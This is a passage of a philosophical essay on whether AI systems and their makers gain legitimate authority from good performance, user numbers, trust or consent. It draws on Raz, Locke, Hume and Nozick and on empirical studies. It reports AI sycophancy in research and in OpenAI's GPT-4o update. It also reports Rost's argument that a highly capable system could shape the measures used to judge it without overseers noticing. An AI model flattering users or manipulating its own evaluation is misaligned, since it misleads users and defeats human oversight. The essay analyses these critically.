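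Raz's account has more difficulty with democracy. Hershovitz argued in an earlier paper that the legitimacy of democratic law depends on how people made it as well as on how good it is. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, agrees that an account based entirely on the soundness of outcomes cannot explain democratic authority. Such an account cannot explain, for instance, why the loser of a fair vote should comply when she has good evidence that the majority was wrong. A follower of Raz could answer that people already have a reason to treat one another as equals, and that accepting the result of a fair vote is often the best way to act on that reason. Fairness would then be one of the reasons that an authority must help people act on.

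That answer seems right, and if it is, test scores alone cannot establish political authority on Raz's account. Residents have reason to settle common questions as equals, and a council might help them do that better than an AI system would, even if it allocated housing less efficiently. To show that the system had authority over the residents, we would have to count that reason too, and no benchmark of housing decisions does so.

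### When everyone follows the same system

The kitchen staff had reason to obey the chef partly because everyone else did. Raz emphasized this point in politics, where he thought there was a strong case that no authority could be legitimate unless people generally obeyed it. Much of its value lies in solving coordination problems, in which what each person should do depends on what others will do. For example, a wise person whom nobody has heard of cannot get a country to drive on the same side of the road.

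An AI system can be in the chef's position. On a single-track road over a hill, an app might tell drivers at each end when to set off so that they don't meet halfway. If almost all of them follow it, each driver does best to follow it too, and one who trusts his own judgement and sets off early will meet another car and have to reverse. A cleverer app with only four users would be useless. The size of the user base therefore helps justify the app's directions, because without it they would not help anyone do what they have reason to do.

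This is a better argument from user numbers than the one in B1 to B4, because it doesn't assume that the drivers endorse the app or have consented to it. They can loathe it and still have good reason to wait for the signal. So a party can acquire some claim to compliance just by having de facto authority, which sounds like a licence for whoever gains that authority first.

This licence, though, covers only matters where people need to coordinate. If fifty million people ask a chatbot about back pain, their numbers may be evidence that its advice is good, but they don't make the advice any better. Even where people do need to coordinate, the licence covers only directions that help them do so. An app that sent drivers on a longer route to take them past a sponsor's café would breach the dependence thesis, however many people obeyed.

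The licence also doesn't settle which rules the coordinator should choose. Cars on the hill could take turns, ambulances and school buses could go first, or the company could sell early slots to whoever paid most. Once everyone follows one of these schemes, each driver has a reason to keep to it, because crossing at the wrong moment is dangerous under any of them. Each scheme passes the test once it is running, so the test can't explain why the company should choose between them instead of the drivers or the county council. Making that choice is governing power, and people who complain that a platform rules them are usually objecting to that power.

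The test also doesn't take account of how the app became indispensable. The normal justification thesis compares following a directive with not following it as things now stand. Suppose the company bought the two rival apps, shut them down and then persuaded the county to take out its traffic lights. Drivers would need the app more, so it would pass the test more easily. Raz has a way to deal with this because, as Placani notes, he later wrote that his two conditions are not always sufficient for legitimacy and that other moral considerations may matter. But then those considerations, rather than the service the company provides, determine whether it has authority.

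### Matters people should decide for themselves

The independence condition may rule out a system's authority even where following the system would plainly help. Suppose a program predicts how happy any two people would be together much better than the couples themselves can, and a woman receives its instruction to marry Tom instead of Peter. She would be sensible to consider the reasons for it, but hardly anyone would say that she had a duty to obey. Raz can agree, because it is more important that she chooses her own husband than that she chooses the best one.

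The condition is easy to apply to marriage and to yacht clubs, but harder to apply to cases in between. Suppose a career guidance system tells a young man that he would do better as a nurse than as a carpenter. He should follow his own inclination if the difference is tiny, but if carpentry would ruin his health, perhaps it matters more that he gets the answer right. Placani argues that the value of doing better and the value of deciding for oneself may have no common measure, in which case he can't establish at what point the system acquires authority over him. She also doubts that people can always tell what would count as acting more reasonably. A safe, dull job and a risky, absorbing one may each be reasonable, and then the system can't make a more reasonable choice between them than he can.

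Placani presents these as problems for Raz, whose account requires that people can recognise a legitimate authority. His condition is still useful, because many cases are clear. For example, few people think it important to decide for themselves which medicines are dangerous together. But the unclear cases include much of what people now ask AI systems about, such as what to study, how to bring up a child and whether to leave a job. For a schoolchild, they even include arithmetic, because the point of the exercise is to work out the answer herself.

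Raz stated the condition for individuals, and one might extend it to whole communities. Amodei's remark that we should never trade self-determination for efficiency reads like a version for countries. The extension needs some defence, because when a town votes on its own plans, residents don't each decide for themselves. A resident who voted against a new bypass but gets it anyway may think she has swapped one ruler for another, unless she has reason to regard a decision in which she had an equal say as partly her own. Many democrats think she does have such a reason, but it isn't part of Raz's theory.

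### Checking the record of a more capable system

On Raz's account, people can rely on an authority's record without understanding its reasoning, much as most of us take medicines without knowing how they work. Lazar says three things can make it reasonable to rely on a system whose workings we can't see: empirical verification, trust, and interests aligned with our own. He says all three are often missing when organisations use computers to exercise power over people. Someone whose insurer uses an algorithm to turn her down usually can't inspect the algorithm's results, has no particular reason to trust the company, and knows that it makes money by avoiding people like her.

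A record that is good evidence overall can still be poor evidence about the cases that matter most. A hundred hulls are enough to distinguish a judge who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. But only ten of those hulls are wooden. The system would typically get four of them right and the buyer seven, and a gap that size in ten cases could easily be luck. To be sure that she should trust her own judgment about wooden hulls, she would need to see many more of them or have other evidence, such as knowing that the developer trained the system only on modern hulls. The same problem arises for people in unusual circumstances, because the record contains few cases like theirs.

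More data or better access would reduce these ordinary difficulties, but Rost argues that a vastly more capable system would create a deeper one. He thinks theories of government have always assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but the gap is limited. Legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target, and can question or replace the bank's governor. Each of these checks works separately, so a bank that is secretive about its reasoning may still have to answer to parliament.

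Rost calls a gap in capability radical when the overseers can no longer evaluate the system's performance themselves. All the checks depend on that ability, so he expects them to fail together. Making the system's reasoning visible would not help much, because we could see every step and still not follow it. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and distinguishes it from opacity, where we lack the tools to see how a system reasons. By contrast, a diligent reader can work through a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult.

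Rost regards Raz's theory as the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, because it requires only a record of better results. But judging that record means comparing what happened under the system with what would have happened otherwise, and Rost sees two obstacles to this. A system with wide powers changes the world so much that people may no longer be able to estimate what would have happened without it. It can also anticipate and shape the measures people will use to judge it, and its overseers may be unable to notice. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so his argument doesn't depend on its being hostile.

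Rost's argument is strongest for broad, slow-moving tasks like running an economy. It is weaker for many others, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. You don't have to play chess well to tell who won, and the boat buyer learns whether a hull was sound when she strips off the paint. The gap in ability between people and present systems also varies by activity, and in many activities people can still recognise a bad decision. Where they can, they can still use Raz's test, but a system that passes it may still lack a right to give orders, as in the tax software example.

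A government could keep the test usable for longer by leaving humans in charge of some districts and comparing them with the rest, at least on matters that stay within a district's borders. Each year of good results would make this harder to defend, because people in the comparison districts would be getting worse decisions than their neighbours for the sake of an experiment whose outcome looked obvious. Sooner or later someone would propose ending the experiment, and once it ended, nobody could tell if the system got worse.

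## What user numbers and public trust show

People in the comparison districts would probably ask for the system, and someone who appeals to users would say that this matters more than any test. The appeal to users moves from a headcount (B1) to the conclusion that the people counted endorse the system (B2). But we can't tell from a headcount, any more than from a supermarket's sales figures, whether people came for the quality or had nowhere else to go.

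### Why use looks like approval

OpenAI has said that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56% of US adults used generative AI in late 2025, up from 48% early that year.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. It has an advantage over surveys, because someone may tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots and then use one ten times a day. Her choice is also informed, because after writing a hundred emails with a chatbot, she knows whether it helps. If it doesn't, she can easily try another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the people they surveyed used 2.6 AI products on average.

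The survey also estimated how much AI tools are worth to users. In March 2026 the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single offer of between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 the previous July. Over a year and across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion, while the main AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14 billion. On these figures, users value AI at far more than they pay for it.

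This is good evidence that AI is useful to a lot of people, even though the offers were hypothetical. But the average is high because some users value AI very highly (12% turned down $500). The median was about $11, so roughly half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. These valuations were also for AI in general, and they didn't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. You might want a lot of money to go without running water for a month and still think that the water company shouldn't set its own charges.

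Some users may not have chosen to use AI. In the same survey, 48.6% of respondents used it for work, and they tended to value it more. Many no doubt found it helpful, but an employee whose manager insists on it would also want a lot of money to give it up, since she might lose her job. The survey's figures don't separate these two groups. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the large technology companies, says that firms across the economy are forcing AI into their workflows because they feel they must have an "AI strategy". To the extent that this is true, user numbers reflect what managers want, which may differ from what their staff want.

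### Staying with what is already there

People also use products that someone else chose for them. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. The company attributes this to the quality of its product, while the US Justice Department argued that Google secured its position partly through contracts that made it the default search engine. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively.

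*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on why people use Google. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop search users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked some participants to choose a search engine, paid others to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and paid others to make Bing their default for two days. They then compared these groups with participants they had left alone.

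Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. The researchers guided each person through the steps, so switching took little effort, but only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing. Among Bing users, 14% moved to Google. If people used Google only to avoid the effort of switching, many more of them should have left.

Many more people chose Bing after trying it. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. After the two weeks, they chose again, this time without payment, and a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who got the offer, compared with the 1.2% who chose Bing without the trial. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

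The researchers gave no further instructions to the people they paid to change their default for two days. Two months later, Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 46%. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who still used it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues estimated from these results that Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. They also calculated that making Bing everyone's default would leave the average person $73 a year worse off, because many people strongly prefer Google. The participants were better educated and richer than American adults overall, and the experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder. Three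 of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

Most Google users prefer Google, but many prefer it to a rival they have barely tried. Their endorsement is real, though less informed than Google's market share suggests.

The same may be true of AI built into familiar products. The AI Now Institute points out that Google has added its Gemini model to its search engine and that Microsoft is pushing its Copilot assistant in office software, a market it dominates. Someone who reads an AI summary above her search results has used AI without deciding to. ChatGPT better supports the argument from user numbers, because people had to seek it out when it launched without a search engine or office suite behind it.

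### Wishing that nobody used it

An attentive and well-informed choice can still be poor evidence of approval if what each person wants depends on what everyone else does. If people at a concert start to stand up, you may stand too because you can't see otherwise, and still wish everyone would sit down.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern in social media. They asked more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake, what it would take to get them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked about leaving alone, about leaving when the other students taking part at their university had also been offered money to leave, and about a plan that would deactivate the accounts of all those students, themselves included. The average valuations among active users were:

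| What the student was valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when the others have offers to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Having everyone leave, including herself | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, in the top row, these students liked TikTok a good deal. Yet 60% of its users would have paid to get everyone off it, as would 46% of Instagram's users. Both results can hold because being left out is unpleasant. In the researchers' model, the price of quitting alone equals the value a user places on the platform's existence minus the value she places on being the only person without it. For the average TikTok user, the platform's existence is worth minus $24 and quitting alone costs $55, so being the only one without it must be about $79 worse for her than a world where nobody has TikTok. The Hamilton Project's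 *Product market traps in social media* (2026) notes that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave the researchers for continuing to use the app.

To check whether the students just disliked phones or big technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which do less harm to people who don't have them. The average user wanted those apps to exist. A more serious limitation is that only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study (57% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram). People willing to leave TikTok may like it less than those who aren't.

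Some of the same economists then studied demand for AI. In the two main experiments of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. The parents named a price for each of several scenarios, which differed in the share of other teenagers in their area who used AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average price rose by more than 60%. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI had little effect on how good parents thought it was, so they do not seem to have treated its popularity as evidence of quality. Many said they were afraid their child would fall behind.

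The researchers also told some of the parents about a study in which pupils who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects but were willing to pay just as much for it. However, the warning raised the share who preferred a world in which no students were allowed to use AI to 57%, from 44% among parents who had heard only about its benefits.

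A company could truthfully report strong demand from these parents even though a large share of its customers would support a ban on the product. The market, which the Townhall article calls a form of democracy, can't register that view, because a parent can buy or refuse the subscription but can't remove it for everyone. Traps like this arise only where people compete or fear being left out. A person who doesn't ask a chatbot about soup, for example, doesn't fall behind neighbours who do. Also, most of the parents who had not seen the warning did not prefer a world without AI for students.

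### Preferring the flattering answer

People can often tell whether an answer is good, but they also like answers that flatter them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or praises its users too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had voted that the writer of each post was at fault, but in 51% of cases the models answered that the writer was not.

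The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. After talking to the flattering version, people rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

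Whether the flattered participants were worse off is partly a matter of judgement. Some of them may have been in the right, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did. But the participants preferred a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done, and such a chatbot can't help people find out whether they were wrong.

OpenAI ran into the same problem with its own users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably contributed. Before the launch, some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who had tried the update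 seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release, and later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had direct evidence that users approved, yet it concluded that it should have given more weight to a few people's doubts. User feedback supported the launch and then, within a few days, helped lead the company to reverse it, so defenders of the market could fairly say that users did influence the outcome. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Daily user counts can't distinguish short-term approval from long-term satisfaction.

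### Counting votes

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, ranks AI systems by users' votes instead of by how many users they have. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a visitor types a question, receives answers from two models whose names she can't see, and picks the answer she finds more helpful. The site turns these choices into scores like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a player who is 100 points ahead can expect to win about 64% of the time. Since visitors don't know which model is which, defaults and brand loyalty can't affect their votes.

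*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site allowed a small group of companies to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Each score depends partly on who happened to vote and what they asked, so publishing only the best of several scores tends to overstate how good a model is. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

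Each vote was genuine, but the companies could choose which results the public saw. The voters also said only which answer they preferred. Someone who prefers one explanation of a tax rule to another hasn't said whether the company that produced it should decide what millions of people can ask about tax.

### What people say they trust

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes how research on people's attitudes to AI decision-making has developed. Early studies found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. More recent evidence suggests that attitudes depend on the context, and that designers can change them, for example by having the system give reasons. A single level of public trust that could justify using AI everywhere is therefore unlikely to exist. People might accept a program that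 times traffic lights but strongly object to one that sentences burglars.

If a poll found that most people trusted their chatbot more than their member of parliament, politicians ought to worry, but the result might only mean that people had a very low opinion of politicians. Most people probably trust their vet more than their MP, too, but they don't want vets to write the tax code. Someone who says she trusts her vet means that the vet is honest and knows about animals. Similarly, someone who says "I trust ChatGPT" may mean that its answers are usually right, which credits it with epistemic authority. Pollsters would have to ask a further question to find out whether she thinks it should have practical authority.

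Trust can also rise for bad reasons. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more, although it was no more honest or knowledgeable about their quarrels. A company could try to improve its results in such polls by making its chatbot more agreeable.

### Believing that someone has a right to rule

Descriptive legitimacy requires people to believe that a system has a right to decide. They can use a system, like its answers and trust it without believing this. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber distinguished power that comes from a party's position in the market from power that people obey because they think they ought to. A large bank can dictate terms to businesses that need its credit, whatever they think of it. People who obey out of duty may do so because their ancestors did, because they are devoted to a remarkable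 leader, or because the ruler holds office under rules that they accept. On this account, a company with a billion users may have no more descriptive legitimacy than the bank has.

The political theorist David Beetham thought that Weber's successors had overemphasized belief. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he argued that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by the rulers and the ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled express consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. A social media company that bans someone under its published rules does well on the first criterion. It does less well on the second if most of its users think a private company shouldn't write rules about public debate. On the third, people don't generally understand opening an app as accepting someone's rule.

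Engel explains that Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation. A government has it when voters put its leaders in power and can remove them at the next election. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems. When critics complained that voters had too little control over the European Union's institutions, its defenders replied that the institutions could also earn legitimacy through achievements such as the common market. Arguing that an AI system has authority because it performs well is a similar claim. Arguing that it has authority because many people use it sounds more like an appeal to input legitimacy, but customers can only take their business elsewhere and cannot replace the people in charge, as voters can.

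Engel and two colleagues tested whether people care more about having a say in a decision (input legitimacy) or about its results (output legitimacy). Participants did a tedious task for money and were supposed to pay 30% of their earnings in tax, which would go to organisations on a list of ten. By default, a computer picked the recipient at random, but participants could pay to have a say. They paid more, and were more honest about their tax, when their say was greater. The researchers concluded that people wanted influence mainly as a way to get the results they preferred, since most participants also believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable.

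This conclusion only slightly supports the appeal to results. Wanting a good outcome is an ordinary reason to want a say. The experiment offered participants a vote or a random draw, so it doesn't show whether they would have accepted a wise stranger picking good charities for them. Engel notes that a government's success in solving problems does not directly make people believe it is legitimate. People may not know what it has achieved, and most solutions favour some groups over others.

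In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that making AI systems safer or more accurate will not settle whether the public accepts their rule. People will accept it only if they recognise the power as rightful, and, he writes, "Performance doesn't guarantee recognition." He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people would still ask who had put it in charge.

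Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. By the usual measures of a communications medium, the platforms were a great success, because they let far more people publish and organise than ever before. Yet the public came to question why a handful of companies should decide what everyone could see and say. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about posts and publishes reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can make how a company uses its power more acceptable but cannot explain why the company should have that power. He suggests that law can help supply the missing recognition.

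If Abiri is right, social media is a counterexample to the step from B1 to B2, because huge numbers of people used the platforms while doubting their right to rule. It fits less well with his practical warning that systems without recognition will meet resistance and regulation. The platforms have met plenty of both but kept an enormous audience. A company whose users find it hard to leave may operate for a long time without their belief in its legitimacy. Legislators and users may then disagree about how urgent the problem is.

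### Whether belief could be enough

If nearly everyone believed that an AI company had a right to set the terms on which they search or learn, that might seem enough to give the company that right. When a village accepts its oldest resident's decisions about who may graze sheep where, it seems presumptuous for an outsider to say that she has no right to make them.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that such a belief can be mistaken, as the public's good opinion of Enron was. The villagers would probably agree. They accept the old woman because she is fair and received the role in the customary way. If they learned that she had been taking bribes for years, they would say that they had been wrong about her, not that she had been entitled to decide until they found out.

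Stone and Mittelstadt think public belief is unusually poor evidence that an automated system's power is rightful. Such belief could count as evidence because people often notice when someone abuses power. But the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider whether it should have its power, and the more readily they overlook its misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt call this embeddedness. An automated system inside a platform that people already depend on benefits from the platform's embeddedness as well as its own. Such systems also seem objective, and companies often keep their workings secret.

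Embeddedness is a serious problem for the appeal to users in particular. If having a lot of users tends to make people accept a company's power, their acceptance can't independently confirm that the company earned it. Familiarity can also inform people's judgment. The Google users who tried Bing came to think better of it, and at least some of them had learned something true. Telling knowledge from habit would require finding out whether people could compare the system with a real alternative and what they knew about how the company ran it. Anyone who requires that kind of comparison and knowledge is no longer treating people's belief in a company's legitimacy as enough to establish it.

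Stone and Mittelstadt still want researchers to study what the public believes, because companies need public support to keep operating and campaigners can use that need to change how companies behave. They cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Those campaigners could tell the public what went on in a factory, but they would find it harder to explain what a ranking system does when its owner keeps the design secret and its users have little idea what it left out.

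## Whether use amounts to consent, and consent to a right to govern

Even if users know an AI system well and approve of it, their approval (B2) is not an act of consent (B3). You can think highly of a surgeon without agreeing to an operation. The appeal to users must therefore identify an act by which users gave the company power over them. They may have done this by clicking "I agree" when they opened an account, or by using the product.

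### What makes an agreement binding

Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting, so it must meet certain conditions. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the person consenting must know enough to make a considered decision and have reasonable alternatives. A. John Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, writes that consent doesn't bind her if the other party got it through exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, and that most legal systems won't enforce some agreements, such as an agreement to become a slave. Consent must also come from the person affected, or from someone entitled to act for her, and it covers only what she agreed to, so a patient who consents to having her appendix removed has not consented to other surgery.

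A man who opens a chatbot account to get help with a wedding speech almost certainly doesn't read the terms of service, but a lease binds a tenant who didn't read it. The bigger problem is that the terms would have told him little about the rules governing the chatbot's answers. Lazar complains that GPT-4's refusals corresponded only obscurely to OpenAI's vague terms, and that a refusal might come from a separate filter, the underlying model or later training. Lazar welcomes Anthropic's decision to publish the principles on which it trained Claude. But the first version mixed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and did not rank its principles. This left the model largely to work out how to apply them, so a user who accepted such rules was mostly agreeing to the model's interpretation.

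The man's agreement comes closer to meeting the other conditions. His choice is voluntary, because he could use a rival chatbot or ask his sister to help. He is the person affected, though the bride would be too if he pasted in her emails. He has agreed only to some rules for using one product, and he has little to complain about if it won't write an obscene joke. So a company can gain a modest right to set rules for casual users when they click "I agree".

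A woman whose job application goes through a screening program is in a much worse position. She may not know the program exists, and nobody can consent to something they don't know about. Even if the employer tells her about it, Stone and Mittelstadt think informed consent arguably also requires knowing what data the vendor trained it on and how the employer uses the score. She may also have no reasonable alternative. They say this can happen when a single body controls what people need, as a court does for a defendant; when every provider uses such systems; or when the only provider that doesn't is out of reach, like a school at the other end of the county. If every large employer in her trade screens by computer, she can refuse only by changing trade. Applying for one job as a warehouse manager also doesn't mean she has agreed to let the vendor keep her score and sell it to other warehouses.

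Any right the employer has to screen her comes from its existing power to choose its staff, not from her consent.

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-risk systems, because people can reasonably go without a service only when it is not very important to them. They point out that poorer people have fewer alternatives, so by a consent test, illegitimate systems would disproportionately affect them. They also doubt that everyone could understand these systems well enough to consent meaningfully. Their standard of understanding seems too strict, since patients can validly consent to general anaesthetics without knowing how they work, provided they know the risks and the alternatives. But even with a better explanation of the system, the warehouse manager would still have nowhere else to apply.

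### Consent by use

Many people who use an AI system never click to agree to anything, so someone who appeals to users might treat use itself as consent. John Locke argued similarly about governments in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He believed that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Since few people expressly promise to obey, he held that they also consent tacitly by enjoying any part of a government's territory, whether they own land there, take lodgings for a week, or merely travel on the highway.

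Locke's argument supports only a limited claim to authority by an AI company. He thought that someone who tacitly consents to a government by using its territory has to obey it only while he is using it, and that this no more makes him a member of the society than staying with a family makes a guest the householder's subject. The guest has to follow the rules of the house only while he is there. By the same reasoning, a student who uses an AI tutor should follow its rules while she is logged in, but the company gains no say over how she studies afterwards or what her school should teach.

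Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, but most people think they owe allegiance to their government from birth. Many are also not free to emigrate, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume wrote that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on the ship, though he "was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left.

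Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought governments had almost never had it. In his view, the truest example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. A man who chooses to use an AI system to help write a wedding speech is rather like this foreigner. A clerk who arrives at work to find that software now assigns her tasks and scores her letters is more like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep. She took the job willingly, but that was before the software was put in charge of her work.

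If the sleeper should obey the captain in a storm even though he did not consent, it is because the passengers need direction, as the drivers on the single-track road did.

Simmons refined the idea of tacit consent by asking when silence counts as agreement. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells his example of a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of on Thursday, and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so everybody has agreed. Silence counts as agreement only under certain conditions. Two that T. R. Edward mentions in discussing the example are that people have a reasonable period in which to object and that objecting is fairly easy. Simmons also required, in his original 1976 paper, that objecting not have extremely bad consequences for those who object.

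Suppose a chatbot company emails its users that new terms will apply from the first of the month, and that anyone who keeps using the product accepts them. Users have time to object, but they can do so only by leaving, whereas a board member who would prefer to meet on Thursday can say so without losing her seat. Silence may count as consent from someone who uses the chatbot once a fortnight, because she can easily leave, but silence from someone who has built a small business around it mainly shows that she wants to keep the business.

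Raz had a more basic doubt about whether use amounts to consent. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes his example of a park where a notice says that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People usually go in to enjoy themselves, not to take on an obligation. On Raz's definition, someone consents only if she believes that her act will change other people's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. Clicking "I agree" might meet this definition, but asking a chatbot how long to boil an egg doesn't. Visitors should still follow the park's rules, because whoever runs it is entitled to make them. If AI companies have a similar right over their products, they can set rules for users without claiming that use is consent.

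Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a version of Locke's view in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, and contrary evidence can rebut that presumption. On this reading, a billion users would create a presumption in the company's favour. Evidence like the surveys of students and parents could rebut it for many of them, since people who wish nobody used a product have probably not agreed to let its maker rule them.

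### When leaving is a real option

Lazar rejects the argument that users accept a company's authority when they accept its terms and conditions. He writes that consent to digital services "is not worth the paper it isn't written on", and he doubts that better consent forms would solve the problem. One reason is that companies can use the data people share to draw conclusions about others who never agreed, and nobody has the authority to impose the burdens of her own consent on other people. A more serious reason is that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and opting out of the digital world is too difficult to be one. Lazar gives consent some role in justifying private digital power, but not the main one.

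A company could fairly answer that people can stop using one chatbot without leaving the digital world. If a person dislikes one company's refusal to discuss medicines, she can try another company. But switching won't help if all the leading companies refuse, or if she objects to having any machine judge her tenancy application.

A product being hard to give up also does not prove that people have no choice, because the product may simply be very good. A pianist who would be miserable without her piano is not in the piano maker's power. It is more useful to ask how badly off people would be without the product than how much they gain from it. Someone who used to write decent letters for himself can go back to doing so, but a bank customer cannot go back to branches and a telephone line that the bank has replaced with a chatbot.

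A product can also become a necessity because so many other people use it, even if no one has done anything wrong. Once most clerks draft letters with AI, a clerk who doesn't may lose their job.

Consent also has to be revocable. Lazar says withdrawing it should reverse the permission it gave. A user can close her account, but the company can't easily remove what its models have learned from her conversations.

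### The market's defence

Defenders of the market may object that this treats buying a product too solemnly. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, gives them a powerful argument. Nozick asks readers to imagine any distribution of wealth they consider just, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. Over the season a million people happily pay to see him, leaving him with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. If the first distribution was just and people moved to the second voluntarily, Nozick asks, how could the second be unjust?

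Nozick's argument about wealth could be extended to power. Suppose a billion people try a chatbot, find it useful and keep using it. Each gives away only what is theirs, but together they give one company great influence over how people write and search. A government would apparently have to forbid some of their harmless choices to prevent this.

The market's defenders also claim that competition disciplines companies better than elections discipline governments. One voter among seventy thousand almost never changes the result, so she has little reason to study the candidates, whereas a customer gets the product she picks. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that people therefore make better-informed choices when they vote with their feet than when they vote at the ballot box. A customer can also leave at any time instead of waiting years for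 an election, and she can get her chatbot from one company and her maps from another, while a voter has to take a party's whole programme. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days, which is faster than all but a few parliaments repeal a bad law.

These are real advantages, but they are greatest when a choice affects only the person who makes it. Influence in a market also depends on spending, so a bank that buys fifty thousand licences may have more influence over a chatbot than fifty thousand people who use the free version. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave when it falls, which deprives a firm of its best critics. Even if competition leads companies to write better rules than parliaments would, a company is in the position of Estlund's expert, who may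 be correct but still has to justify his authority.

In 1977 the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that Nozick was wrong to think Chamberlain's deal leaves the people who stayed at home unaffected. They have the same money, but what it can do for them depends on how much other people have. Cohen thought one good reason to limit anyone's wealth, however he came by it, was to stop him from gaining too much power over others. Fans who cared about this might hesitate to pay the 25 cents. Their children, who had bought no tickets, would also have to live in the resulting society.

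Cohen's point applies to AI too. Suppose nine families in ten buy an AI tutor, and the local school starts to set homework as if every child had one. A family without one has lost no money and signed nothing, but its daughter must now use the tutor on the company's terms or fall behind.

Nozick's supporters can reply that free choices affect bystanders all the time. If a town loses its taste for jazz and the jazz club closes, the last fan has no right to make his neighbours go back. The supporters are right that losing something because of other people's choices does not by itself give someone grounds for complaint. But the girl, unlike the jazz fan, comes under rules that a company writes.

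### Earnings and rules

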